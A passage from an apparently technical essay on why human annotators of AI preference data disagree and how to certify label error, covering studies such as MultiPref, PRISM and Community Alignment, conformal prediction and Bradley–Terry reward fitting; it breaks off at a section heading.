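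"Diverging Preferences" counts a comparison as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% of all MultiPref comparisons and 15% of all HelpSteer2 comparisons, each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it. Agreement between annotators, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was low, at 0.268 in MultiPref and 0.389 in HelpSteer2.

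These rates alone don't identify the source of the disagreement. In every version of the worked example, four randomly chosen people are not unanimous on about 43% of comparisons, which is close to the MultiPref figure. The HelpSteer2 rate would also have been lower if Zhang and colleagues had not restored the comparisons with the most disagreement, which NVIDIA had left out of its first release.

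To find the causes, the researchers read 100 diverging comparisons from each dataset and drew up ten categories. Three of the researchers then independently coded 50 new comparisons from each dataset. A disagreement could have several causes, so the percentages add up to about 160%.

| Cause | What annotators disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Which reading of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
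| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Whether to use lists, headings or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much expertise to assume in the reader | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether a safety concern justifies holding back | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether the model should say that it can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
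| Comply or refuse | Whether to answer the request at all | 5% | 4% |
| Two refusals | Which way of refusing is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | How much a mistake in a response matters, or whether there is one | 14% | 24% |

One MultiPref prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response answered in 356 words and the other in 53. A HelpSteer2 prompt told the model to pretend to be a database server. In one response the model described itself as robust and scalable, and in the other it displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Careful people could choose either response in these cases. The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotator error.

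The percentages are rough. With 50 comparisons, the 38% for verbosity has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, and with 100 it would still be nearly 10. The coders agreed only moderately on the full set of causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

The coding also could not have detected slips, which is a larger problem. None of the ten categories covers careless votes, and the "errors" category refers to mistakes in the responses. Two responses nearly always differ in length or format, so a coder can find a sensible reason for a vote that the annotator cast by accident. Coding a set of unanimous comparisons in the same way would show whether these differences are more common where people disagree. The taxonomy is good evidence that reasonable people could disagree about these comparisons, but it doesn't show what share of the dissenting votes were sincere.

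### Asking the same person twice

Few preference datasets include retests. One exception comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response both times on 68% of them. They did so on 17 of the 29 comparisons where their first preference was slight (59%) and on 34 of the other 46 (74%).

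If every change came from independent slips at a constant rate, 68% consistency would mean that one answer in five was a slip. These participants matched their own earlier choices less often than InstructGPT's contractors matched each other (72.6%). The comparison is loose because the tasks differed, the sample was tiny, and some changes may have been to the "about the same" option. Still, this inconsistency is a good reason not to treat every minority vote as a firm opinion.

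Annotators can be much steadier than this on other tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. They agreed poorly about similarity of meaning, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.329. But when they re-rated some pairs after a long delay, in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the old one. This suggests that each person had a fairly steady standard and that the standards differed, although one point is a generous allowance on a five-point scale. The alpha alone could not have shown this, because it would also be low if people applied a shared standard erratically.

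### Repeated ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many annotations do not reflect genuine preferences. In each of two datasets, they looked for people who had rated the same or similar content more than once. In PRISM, 1,500 participants from 75 countries scored chatbot responses. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers called a person's ratings of the same or similar content inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart.

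By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs of ratings in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. Both figures include some reasonable differences. The PRISM search matched prompts, and only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs also had identical responses. In many of the others, the annotator may have liked one answer more. The paper also reports that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of pairs, close to the 55% rate in a larger pool of about 44,000 pairs with similar prompts. Many of those pairs are probably different answers to one prompt.

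The PluriHarms ratings come from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them the researchers considered one prompt more harmful than the other. By their coding, the annotator had correctly rated the more harmful prompt higher in 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" pairs of ratings. The other three pairs of prompts are a fairer test because they ask for the same thing in different words. For these, 70.8% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other and 16.7% were more than 30 points apart. One annotator rated a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 for harm in one wording and 0 in the other.

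The strictest test in PRISM used 44 cases in which the same person had given the same response to the same prompt, from the same model, scores at least 15 points apart. The researchers classified each case by hand:

| Classification | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A standard friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
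| Measurement artefact | 4 | A response that only repeated the prompt | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled view | 1 | Agreement that no one who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 |

An annotator may see a neutral answer about Kanye West as either balanced or evasive, and score it on whichever impression comes first. A difference of opinion seems less likely to explain scores of 10 and 100 for the same greeting.

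These cases offer little support for Ghafouri and colleagues' claim that such failures are common in the value judgements that matter most for alignment. Only four of the 44 involved contested values. Another 26 were pleasantries or factual questions, and these included all 25 non-attitudes. The researchers also used the type of content as one of their criteria for the classification, which partly explains why the two match so closely. Because they selected only inconsistent ratings, the 57% classified as non-attitudes is a share of the inconsistencies and does not measure how common non-attitudes are in PRISM as a whole.

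Scores also differ from preference labels in that an annotator's scores can change while their preferences stay the same. Someone who rates more generously on Tuesday may give a response 80 after giving it 60 on Monday, but still rank it above the same alternative both times.

### Removing the inconsistent annotators

The finding that majority harm labels reversed for 18.6% of prompts relies on another measure. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy. For each annotator, they divided the variance of ratings within a theme by the variance in random sets of that person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. The researchers then split the annotators at the median ratio and simulated panels of five.

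According to the main text, removing the half of annotators with higher ratios flipped 18.6% of the majority labels. In an appendix, the majority label flipped on 17 prompts when the panels came only from the more consistent half, and on 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. The more consistent half also rated harm 13.2 points higher on average.

However, a high ratio can reflect careful reading. Suppose one annotator gives every prompt about self-harm a 90, while another gives 90 to a request for methods and 20 to a question about avoiding the risks. The second annotator's ratings vary much more within the theme, so that annotator would look less consistent. This could also explain why "consistent" annotators rated prompts as more harmful, since some of them may have been giving high ratings to whole topics. The flips show that the majority label depends on who is on the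 panel, but they don't show that the removed annotators had no real views.

### Why some disagreement is not pluralism

Researchers who work on pluralistic alignment want AI systems to serve people whose values differ, so they treat disagreement between annotators as information to preserve. Evidence from repeated ratings suggests that they shouldn't do this automatically. A personalised model can only learn a preference that is stable, and a model of the whole distribution of opinion would reproduce random answers along with real opinions. How to handle disagreement also depends on its source. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend discarding or down-weighting non-attitudes, rewriting tasks that people misunderstand, and keeping pluralistic methods for preferences that pass consistency checks.

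One objection is that better noise models could account for these inconsistencies. If someone picks A in 75% of contexts, a developer can record a weak preference for A and train on it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for constructed preferences, where the variation comes from weighing real considerations differently. But they point out that the same model can't distinguish such a person from one who has no view or one who is reacting to the wording. They also argue that inconsistencies won't average out over many labels if they lean one way, as they seem to in the harm ratings, though that evidence has the weakness described above.

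Inattention is another possible explanation. The researchers answer that inconsistencies vary with content and wording, and persist among annotators who pass attention checks. This is reasonable, but people can pass an attention check and still skim later, and they are probably most likely to skim a greeting. Some of the 25 non-attitudes could easily be slips.

They estimate that repeating 5% of a 10,000-item task would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They argue that human feedback remains central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation, in response to the suggestion that it will matter less as developers train on tasks with checkable answers. They concede that nobody yet knows how common these problems are in other datasets, or whether filtering on consistency produces better reward models.

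The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because Zhang and colleagues looked at differences between people, while Ghafouri and colleagues looked at differences between one person's answers. The same annotator can have a lasting dislike of long answers and score greetings erratically. Measuring how much disagreement comes from each source would require repeated votes from several people on the same comparisons, which neither study had.

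### When more than one response is acceptable

A forced choice can also make disagreement look sharper than it is. Two people who would be happy with either response still have to pick one, and if they pick differently, their labels count as a disagreement. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead asked 20 Malaysians to judge each response separately. The prompts came from topics in local online discussions, including religion, language and work. For each of 107 prompts, three participants read three AI responses and marked each one as acceptable or not.

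On 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each acceptable to a majority of the three participants. Keeping only the most accepted response would discard the others. On 44 prompts, responses tied for most accepted, so a tie-breaking rule would have to pick one.

The 79% is weak evidence of several coexisting points of view, because chance would produce almost the same number. Participants accepted 625 of 963 responses, or 65%. If each judgement were independent and had a 65% chance of being "acceptable", about 80% of prompts would have two or more responses with majority support. When the researchers required all three participants to accept a response, the share of prompts with several such responses fell to 21.5%, compared with about 18% by chance.

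Chua and colleagues considered whether some people accept almost anything. Between 71% and 100% of the responses each participant accepted had majority support, and the researchers found no correlation between this share and how many responses the participant accepted. This doesn't rule out random acceptance, because each participant's own vote counts towards the majority. Under the coin-toss assumption, 88% of accepted responses would still have majority support.

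The participants' written reasons are more convincing. On a question about using Malay in a private company, all three participants accepted a response with practical advice. Two also accepted another response because of how it explained the tension between national identity and business communication.

Individual participants often accepted more than one response to the same prompt. They did so in 225 of the 321 cases where a participant judged a prompt (70%). A preference label would have recorded one of those responses as the loser, even though the participant considered it good enough. This supports collecting judgements in a form that allows several acceptable answers. Participants may still have preferred one of the responses they accepted, since someone can accept two responses and clearly prefer one.

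The study can't show how common this is among Malaysians in general, and the researchers don't claim that it can. They selected 44 of the 53 people who registered, and 20 remained in the final sample. They also chose topics on which background might affect what is acceptable, and intended the three responses to represent agreement, disagreement and a balanced position. Ordinary requests to a chatbot may well give different results.

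### Larger datasets that identify annotators

Separating lasting differences from other kinds of disagreement requires many votes per person and several people per prompt. Community Alignment, a dataset from Meta, has both. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes its 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. In each comparison, an annotator chose the best of four responses. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, and at least ten people answered each of 2,582 prompts. Annotators explained their choices in 44% of comparisons. PRISM, by contrast, has a median of 19 comparisons per person and generally one person per prompt.

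The Meta team also surveyed 15,000 people in the same countries, using samples that matched each country's adults on traits such as age, gender and education. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts. Most of the response sets varied along one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from emphasizing security to emphasizing self-expression. The researchers averaged each person's choices to give them a score on each dimension. Scores varied widely within every country, but the distributions looked much the same across countries.

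Part of the spread within countries must be noise. Each person saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions, or seven on each if they were evenly divided. If people picked at random among the traditional, balanced and secular responses (scored 0, 0.5 and 1), their averages over seven prompts would center on 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.15. About a third of them would score below 0.35 or above 0.65 by chance. A good check would be to test whether people's scores on half of their prompts predict their scores on the other half.

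The same project shows that how much annotators disagree depends on which responses they see. Developers usually generate the options by sampling several answers independently from one or more models. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues did this with 21 models, sets of four responses contained a traditional answer only 15% of the time on average. Asking a model to write four responses with diverse values raised this to 60%. If annotators never see the option that would divide them, their agreement is weak evidence that they share the same values. A developer could obtain a low certified mismatch rate on such data and then find much more disagreement after changing how it generates responses.

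### How much demographic groups explain

Many proposals for handling disagreement start by grouping annotators by age, gender, ethnicity or country. How well this works varies a great deal between tasks. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, used demographic traits to predict people's ratings in five datasets:

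| What people rated | Krippendorff's alpha | Strongest demographic predictor | Size of its coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 0.241 | Race | 0.56 |
| Offensiveness | 0.287 | Age | 1.35 |
| Doctor–patient communication | 0.287 | Age | 2.53 |
| Politeness | 0.440 | Race | 1.43 |
| Toxicity of online comments | 0.272 | Age | 2.06 |

The coefficients are only roughly comparable between datasets, but the chatbot ratings, which come from the smaller of the two DICES datasets, had the lowest agreement of the five and the weakest demographic signal. Most of that disagreement must therefore come from something other than demographics. Xu and colleagues also built a model that sends each rating to different sub-networks according to the annotator's demographics. It predicted toxicity ratings better than the models it was compared with for every demographic group, but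 a general language model did better on the chatbot ratings.

*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) attributes 92% of the variance in labels of sexist tweets to the tweets themselves. Demographics and unexplained variation account for the other 8%. Gender and age made no significant difference, but ethnicity did. Annotators from Africa had far lower odds of calling a tweet sexist (an odds ratio of 0.06). A demographic effect that is small on average can therefore be large for a particular group.

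Knowing which person is rating a text usually helps predict the rating more than knowing that person's demographics. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) trained language models to predict how particular people would rate a text, and the models did best when given an identifier for each annotator, which let them learn from that person's other ratings. The paper also cites an earlier study that found the opposite. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographics, politics and psychological traits barely predicted how unreliable an annotator was, as measured by their inconsistency ratio.

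Most of this evidence is about ratings, where one group can be stricter or more lenient than another. Preference labels don't show that kind of difference, because if the responses appear in random order, every group will choose the first one about half the time. In the two-groups version of the worked example, a regression of the votes on group membership alone would find no effect, although membership decides the vote on a quarter of the comparisons. To find the effect, the developer has to include in the regression whatever the groups disagree about, which in that example is length.

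A developer could also group annotators directly by how they vote, but this requires a fair number of votes from each person. The median annotator in Community Alignment made 67 comparisons. If an annotator with that many comparisons chose the shorter response 70% of the time, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points, so the developer could detect a strong preference for short answers but not a mild one.

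## Measuring error without a single correct label

In the two-groups version of the worked example, the same set of labels has a mismatch rate of 0% against the population majority, 17.25% against a random person and 34.75% against a member of the smaller group. All three figures are correct, but each measures error against a different standard, so a certificate has to state its standard as well as its limit.

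### Four ways to define error

Let p be the fraction of a stated population that prefers response A in a comparison. Four standards make sense even when people disagree. The last column shows how labels that always pick the more popular response score in the two-groups version.

| Standard | How to compute it | Question it answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch with a random person | The chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the other response, averaged over comparisons | How often would someone disagree with the label? | 17.25% |
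| Distance from the vote share | The gap between p and the share that the label states, averaged over comparisons | Does the label show how divided people are? | 17.25 points |
| Membership in a set of acceptable answers | The fraction of comparisons on which less than a share τ of people accept the chosen response | Is the label defensible? | 0% with τ = 25% |
| Mismatch within each group | The chance that a random member of the group prefers the other response, averaged over comparisons | Who disagrees with the label? | 9.75% and 34.75% |

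A label that records only the winner implies that 100% of people prefer it, so the average distance between such labels and the vote share is also 17.25 points. Labels that recorded the true share for each comparison would have an average distance of zero.

The acceptable-set standard is the most lenient. If people accept only the response they prefer, labels that picked the less popular response on all 400 of the 70–30 and 55–45 comparisons would also score 0%, although a random person would disagree with 28.75% of the labels in the full set. A low error rate by this standard shows that few of the labels would be rejected by almost everyone, but it doesn't show that the labels closely match anyone's preferences.

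### The floor for a random person

No set of labels can mismatch a random person less often than the average minority vote share. If a label says A, a random person disagrees with probability 1 − p. If it says B, the probability is p. Either way, the expected mismatch is at least the smaller of the two. Choosing the label by chance doesn't help, because the result is a weighted average of p and 1 − p. Over n comparisons, then,

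expected mismatch with a random person ≥ (1/n) × Σ min(pᵢ, 1 − pᵢ)

In the worked example, the right-hand side is 17.25%. The formula depends only on the vote shares, so a better model can't lower this figure. A certificate that a random person would disagree with at most 10% of these labels is therefore false, and the probability that a valid method issues one is at most the method's stated failure probability.

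PAC labelling's expected mismatch rate in the earlier example was only 3%, below the 17.25% floor, because it counts every purchased label as correct. A new random person judging the same comparisons would disagree with about 20.9% of the labels, which is above the floor. A selective certificate can also go below 17.25%, because the floor then depends only on the accepted comparisons.

The proof assumes that everyone gets the same label. In the two-groups version, a labeller that gave each group its own label would mismatch people only 9.75% of the time, so the split between the groups accounts for 7.5 points of the 17.25% floor. With random slips, separate labels would not lower the floor.

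Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, uses the same formula for any number of labels and separates three scoring protocols. Predictions can be scored against one random annotator, the majority of the annotators who happened to vote, or the whole distribution of labels. Each protocol has its own minimum error, which in the worked example is 17.25% against one annotator, 12.2% against a majority of three, and 0.54 bits of cross-entropy against the distribution.

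A developer usually has to estimate the floor from a few votes per comparison. The obvious estimate, the average of the observed minority shares, is too low. With three votes, a 55–45 comparison looks unanimous about a quarter of the time. We would expect this method to give a floor of 11.8% with three votes per comparison and 14.0% with five.

Inoshita found that corrections for this bias disagree widely. The main test used GoEmotions, a set of texts labelled for emotion by an average of 3.41 annotators each. With seven emotion categories, estimates of the floor ranged from 25.8% to 39.1%, and a public classifier's error rate was 38.8%. The classifier could therefore have had plenty of room to improve or none at all. The only claim that held under every estimator was that at least about 33% of the classifier's error was unavoidable. That conservative figure also excludes an estimate of annotators'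 slips. Slips count towards the floor as defined here because a random person's vote may be a slip.

For preference labels, a rougher method avoids most of this difficulty. If two random people disagree on a fraction d of comparisons, the floor must lie between (1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2 and d. The lower end uses the same formula that earlier turned agreement into an error rate, but here it doesn't assume that disagreement is error. The floor equals the lower end when every comparison has the same vote share, and any variation raises it. The floor equals the upper end when every comparison is either unanimous or evenly split. InstructGPT's contractors disagreed 27.4% of the time, so the floor for similar comparisons is between 16.4% and 27.4%. A developer who certified a 10% mismatch with a random contractor on all such comparisons would have made a mistake, because 10% is below that range.

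### Auditing stated vote shares

A labeller can avoid the floor by stating a vote share, such as "70% prefer A", instead of a winner. An audit of the average distance between stated and actual shares needs only two votes per comparison, although estimating any single share to within ten points takes about 100 votes.

Let q be the stated share, and let y₁ and y₂ be the votes of two independently chosen people, with 1 for A and 0 for B. The expected value of

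(q − y₁)(q − y₂)

is (q − p)², the squared distance from the true share. For instance, if q and p are both 0.7, the product is 0.09 when both people choose A (49% of the time), −0.21 when they differ (42%) and 0.49 when both choose B (9%). These average to exactly zero. Averaging the product over a random sample of comparisons therefore estimates the mean squared distance, although two votes reveal very little about any single comparison.

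Each product lies between −0.25 and 1, so the developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to certify a bound from the average. At 95% confidence, the margin is about 0.068 with 500 comparisons and 0.022 with 5,000. In the worked example, labels that assigned 100% to the popular response would have a mean squared distance of 0.054, so the developer would need a few thousand comparisons to reliably distinguish them from labels that give the right shares.

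The two voters have to be a new random pair each time, because otherwise the average would measure two people's tastes instead of the population's. Even a perfect score would not show who disagrees.

### Carrying a certificate over to another standard

A developer whose labels are certified against one reference may need to know what the certificate implies about their error rate against another. Suppose the labels differ from the old reference on a fraction m of comparisons, and the old reference differs from the new one on a fraction h. If a label differs from the new reference, either it differs from the old one or the two references differ, so the new error rate is at most m + h. The same reasoning gives a lower limit of |m − h|. Both limits follow from the triangle inequality, which applies because mismatch rates behave like distances.

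With two possible labels, the exact rate is

e = m + h − 2b

where b is the fraction of comparisons on which both the label and the new standard differ from the old reference. In those cases the label disagrees with the old reference but is right by the new standard.

In the two-groups version, the smaller group's majority differs from the population majority on the 250 split comparisons, so h is 25%. Labels certified within 5% of the population majority therefore have an error rate of 20% to 30% against the smaller group's majority. The rate is 20% if the labels differ from the population majority on 50 of those 250 comparisons, and 30% if they differ on 50 comparisons outside the 250. The larger group's majority always matches the population's, so the 5% limit also applies to that group.

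The calculation also works with real disagreement rates. Jha's crowdworkers and experts chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the pairs where each group agreed internally. Labels certified to differ from the crowd's choices on at most 5% of those pairs could differ from the experts' choices on 4.2% to 14.2% of them.

To use the bound, the developer has to measure h by collecting enough votes from the second group to establish its majority label for each comparison in a random sample. This estimate can also be wrong. If it and the certificate each hold with 95% confidence, both hold together with at least 90% confidence.

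The inequality also limits how closely any single set of labels can match two groups that disagree. If the groups' majorities differ on 25% of comparisons, the labels' error rates against those majorities must add up to at least 25%, so at least one group's rate must be 12.5% or more. A developer can choose how to divide the error between the groups. If the labels follow the smaller group on half of the 250 comparisons where the majorities differ, a random member of either group disagrees with 22.25% of the labels. This makes the groups equal but raises the average mismatch from 17.25% to 22.25%.

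### Deciding whose votes count

Since one label can't match everyone, somebody has to decide whose votes define the reference. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Jury Learning* that majority voting implicitly favours the largest group among the annotators. In their system, the developer specifies a jury, such as six men and six women, evenly split between four ethnic groups. A model trained on individual annotators' ratings predicts how each juror would rate a new comment. The system repeatedly draws juries that fit the specification and combines their predicted ratings into a verdict. It can also find the smallest change to the jury's composition that would reverse the verdict.

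In one study, 18 moderators of online communities specified juries for judging toxic comments. Their juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white people found among the original dataset's annotators, and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people. These juries changed the verdict on 14% of comments. If that figure is the distance h between the old reference and the new one, labels certified to be within 5% of the old reference would disagree with the moderators' juries on 9% to 19% of comments.

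Gordon and colleagues' model predicted individual jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that learned only the combined ratings. That is a large improvement, but the jurors are still simulated, so agreement with them doesn't certify agreement with real people of the same description. To certify that, a developer would need to collect votes from those people.

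If a dataset doesn't say which groups annotators belong to, a developer can at least report separately how often a model's labels match those of the outvoted annotators. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) does this for HateXplain, a dataset of social media posts whose annotators often disagree about whether a post is hateful or merely offensive. On posts with split votes, three models matched the majority label about 70% of the time. This measure doesn't show whether the same people are repeatedly outvoted, because the minority may be different people on each post.

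The paper also tests whether the dissent came from misreading. HateXplain's annotators highlighted the words that justified their labels. In 58.2% of pairs of annotators who chose different labels, more than half of the words highlighted by either annotator were highlighted by both. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. This is good evidence that the annotators noticed the same things in the post but drew the line between "hateful" and "offensive" differently. It is weaker evidence against slips in general, because someone who read carefully but clicked the wrong label would highlight the same words too.

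### Forced choices and response sets

Votes may also misrepresent what people find acceptable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares forced choice, in which people select one answer, with response sets, in which they select every answer they consider reasonable.

Their model describes how a forced-choice vote comes about in three steps:

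1. Each person has a stable response set, which contains the answers they would consistently endorse after careful thought. Call the distribution of these sets in the population θ.
2. Lapses of attention change some of the sets. A matrix E gives the probability of each change.
3. The form requires one answer, so people with several answers in their set pick one. A matrix F gives the probability of each pick.

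The distribution of forced-choice votes is then

O = F(Eθ)

The trouble is that very different values of θ can produce the same O. All three versions of the worked example do so on the 250 split comparisons:

| Version | Accept only A | Accept only B | Accept either | Votes for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random slips | 100% | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| Two groups | 70% | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| No settled preference for 60% of people | 40% | 0% | 60% | 70% |

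Nobody accepts B in the random-slips version, while 30% of people accept it in the two-groups version and 60% in the last one. A developer who required acceptance by at least half the population would reject B in the first two cases and allow it in the third. Guerdan and colleagues prove that even if nobody slips, the votes determine θ only if the form has a separate option for every possible response set. For a preference label, that means adding an option for "either is acceptable". An ordinary "tie" option may not be enough, because people can accept both responses and still prefer one.

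Forced choices can also make a good AI judge look bad. Suppose people who find both responses acceptable tend to pick the shorter one, while the judge tends to pick the longer one. The judge's labels will often differ from theirs even though it agrees with them about what is acceptable. Another judge might score higher because it breaks ties as people do. Guerdan and colleagues found in simulations that these differences in breaking ties affected the choice of judge more than annotators' slips did. Slips affect the human ratings that every judge is compared with, so they usually don't change the ranking of judges, but they do change each judge's measured error rate, which matters more for a certificate.

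The simulations also showed that when the form had an option for every response set, one rating per item led to judges as good as those chosen with three forced-choice ratings per item.

In the first version of the paper, the researchers tested five models on comments that people had rated for toxicity. They measured how often each model would agree with the human population about which comments to remove. The data contained only forced choices, so they had to assume a value for β, the probability that someone who had not chosen "toxic" would still have accepted it as reasonable. With β at 0.3, the usual method chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which agreed with the population on 55% of comments. The best model, Mistral Small, agreed on 84%, a relative difference of about 34%. With β at 0.2 or below, the usual method chose the best model. The 34% loss therefore depends on the assumed β and doesn't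 show how large the loss typically is.

The published version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. There, the judge chosen by forced-choice agreement did up to 31% worse than the one chosen with response sets. This figure is also a maximum, but the wider range of tasks makes it less likely that the problem is limited to toxicity ratings.

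### Conformal prediction with ambiguous labels

Conformal prediction certifies sets of labels. A model scores every possible label for an example, and the developer chooses a cut-off that nearly all the reference labels in the calibration examples pass. The prediction set for a new example contains every label that passes. If the new example is exchangeable with the calibration examples, the set contains its reference label with probability at least 1 − α.

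Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023) point out in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* that this guarantee usually applies to a voted label. They studied photographs of skin conditions for which dermatologists often gave several possible diagnoses and disagreed about them. They combined these opinions into a probability for each of 419 conditions. When they calibrated on the single most probable condition and aimed for 73% coverage, the prediction sets contained that condition about 73% of the time, but the conditions in each set accounted for only 62% of the probability on average. Some sets omitted conditions that the dermatologists considered quite likely.

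Their remedy, Monte Carlo conformal prediction, replaces the voted label of each calibration example with labels drawn at random in proportion to the experts' opinions. With one draw per example, the usual 1 − α guarantee applies to a label drawn the same way for the new example. For preference labels, drawing one vote from a randomly chosen panel is the same as asking one random person, so the guarantee covers a random person's choice even if each panel is too small to estimate the vote share.

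A single draw makes the cut-off depend on luck. Several draws per example make it steadier, but the repeated examples are no longer exchangeable with the new one, and the proven guarantee falls to 1 − 2α. To see why, note that each round of draws gives the new example's label a p-value, roughly the fraction of calibration scores that are no better than its own. The set misses the label if the average p-value is α or less. Whenever that happens, the average of

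max(0, 2 − p-value / α)

is at least 1, so the probability of a miss can't exceed the expected value of this average. A p-value is spread evenly between 0 and 1, or tends to be higher than that. The expected value of each term is then at most the area of a triangle with height 2 and base 2α, which is 2α.

With α at 5%, the method therefore guarantees 90% coverage. Stutz and colleagues observed coverage close to 1 − α. On the skin data, ten draws per example raised average coverage from 62% to the 73% target, and the average set grew from 2.66 to 4.57 conditions. A developer who needs a stronger guarantee can set aside part of the calibration data to correct the averaged p-values. The guarantee then becomes (1 − α)(1 − δ), where δ is a small extra probability of failure.

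*E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) shows how to restore 1 − α coverage without setting data aside. An e-value is a non-negative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 when the candidate label is the true one. In this method, the e-value is the label's error score divided by the average score. An average of e-values is also an e-value, however strongly they depend on one another, and the probability that an e-value reaches 1/α is at most α. This bound is often loose, so the prediction sets can be larger than necessary.

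Preference labels have only three useful sets: {A}, {B} and {A, B}. The set {A, B} always contains the person's choice, so returning it amounts to abstaining. In the worked example, always returning {A} would include a random person's choice 82.75% of the time. To raise that to 90%, an ideal labeller would return {A, B} on all 150 of the 55–45 comparisons and 17 of the 70–30 ones.

That 90% is an average over people as well as comparisons. In the two-groups version, the sets would cover 97.0% of the larger group's choices and 73.7% of the smaller group's. If the developer instead required 90% coverage for each group, the labeller would have to return both responses on 248 of the 250 comparisons that divide the groups, but it could return {A} on all the 55–45 ones. Under the average guarantee, it has to return both responses on only 167 comparisons, and they are different ones.

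*Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Caprio, Stutz and colleagues, 2024) certifies the distribution of opinion by giving a region that contains an example's label distribution with probability at least 1 − α. With two responses and the paper's scoring rule, the region is a one-sided limit such as "at least 60% prefer A". If the calibration shares come from panels of three, however, the guarantee covers the share in another panel of three, which can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. The guarantee is much less informative about the share in the population.

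### When a developer needs one answer

A common objection is that sets and vote shares are hard to act on. A filter must remove a comment or leave it up, and a doctor can't investigate every condition in a long list. Gordon and colleagues similarly complain that a distribution can show a moderator that 40% of people would call a comment toxic, but not who those people are or why they object.

A threshold can turn a distribution or a collection of response sets into a decision. For example, a developer might remove a comment if more than 30% of people consider "toxic" a reasonable description. Choosing 30% over 50% is a policy judgement, and so is using majority voting, which fixes the threshold at half. A developer can change an explicit threshold without collecting new votes.

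Gauthier and colleagues offer another method for people who can only consider a few options. It fixes the size of the set and lets the error level vary from case to case. Applied to preference labels, it would always return one response, with a stated chance of missing the person's choice. The method guarantees that the actual chance of a miss, divided by the stated chance, averages at most 1. But the stated chances may be too cautious to be useful. The method can state 5% only if the rejected response's error score is at least 20 times the average, which would be rare on contested comparisons.

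Collecting response sets may also be less work than it sounds. In the project's code repository, Guerdan suggests that they may be quicker than forced choices on simple comparisons, because people don't have to struggle to break ties, but slower when there are many options. Developers who already have forced-choice data could collect about 100 paired ratings, each with a forced choice and a response set, and use them to estimate the response sets for the rest.

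The objection is strongest for a system that must give everyone the same answer, because no way of reporting disagreement will satisfy two groups that want different things. The developer can still publish one label per comparison and certify the labels' mismatch rate separately for each group. This requires more votes but no change to the labels or the software that uses them.

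## How training turns contested labels into a target

A certificate covers the labels, but users interact with the model that a developer trains on them. Training combines the labels into one score per response, so the effect of a contested label depends on the other labels and on how the developer handles dissenting votes. The developer can train on individual votes, majority labels or votes adjusted for noise. Different responses can score highest depending on this choice, even if nobody made a mistake.

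### Fitting one score to mixed votes

The Bradley–Terry model turns the gap between two responses' scores (r) into a predicted vote share. With only two responses, the best fit reproduces the actual share exactly, whether the dissenting votes are mistakes or sincere preferences.

With three or more responses, one score per response often can't reproduce every vote share. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats the annotator's identity as "hidden context", which affects the votes but isn't an input to the reward model. It proves that the fitted scores rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule that adds up the vote shares each response wins against the others.

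The proof starts from the training loss. At its minimum, the derivative with respect to each response's score is zero, which means that for every response a,

Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ P(a preferred to c)

Both sums run over all the other responses c. The right-hand side is a's actual Borda score, and the left-hand side is the score the model predicts. A response with a higher r has a higher predicted score, so ranking responses by r is the same as ranking them by Borda score. The theorem assumes unlimited votes, equal numbers of votes on every pair, and a reward model flexible enough to give any response any score.

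### An example with three responses

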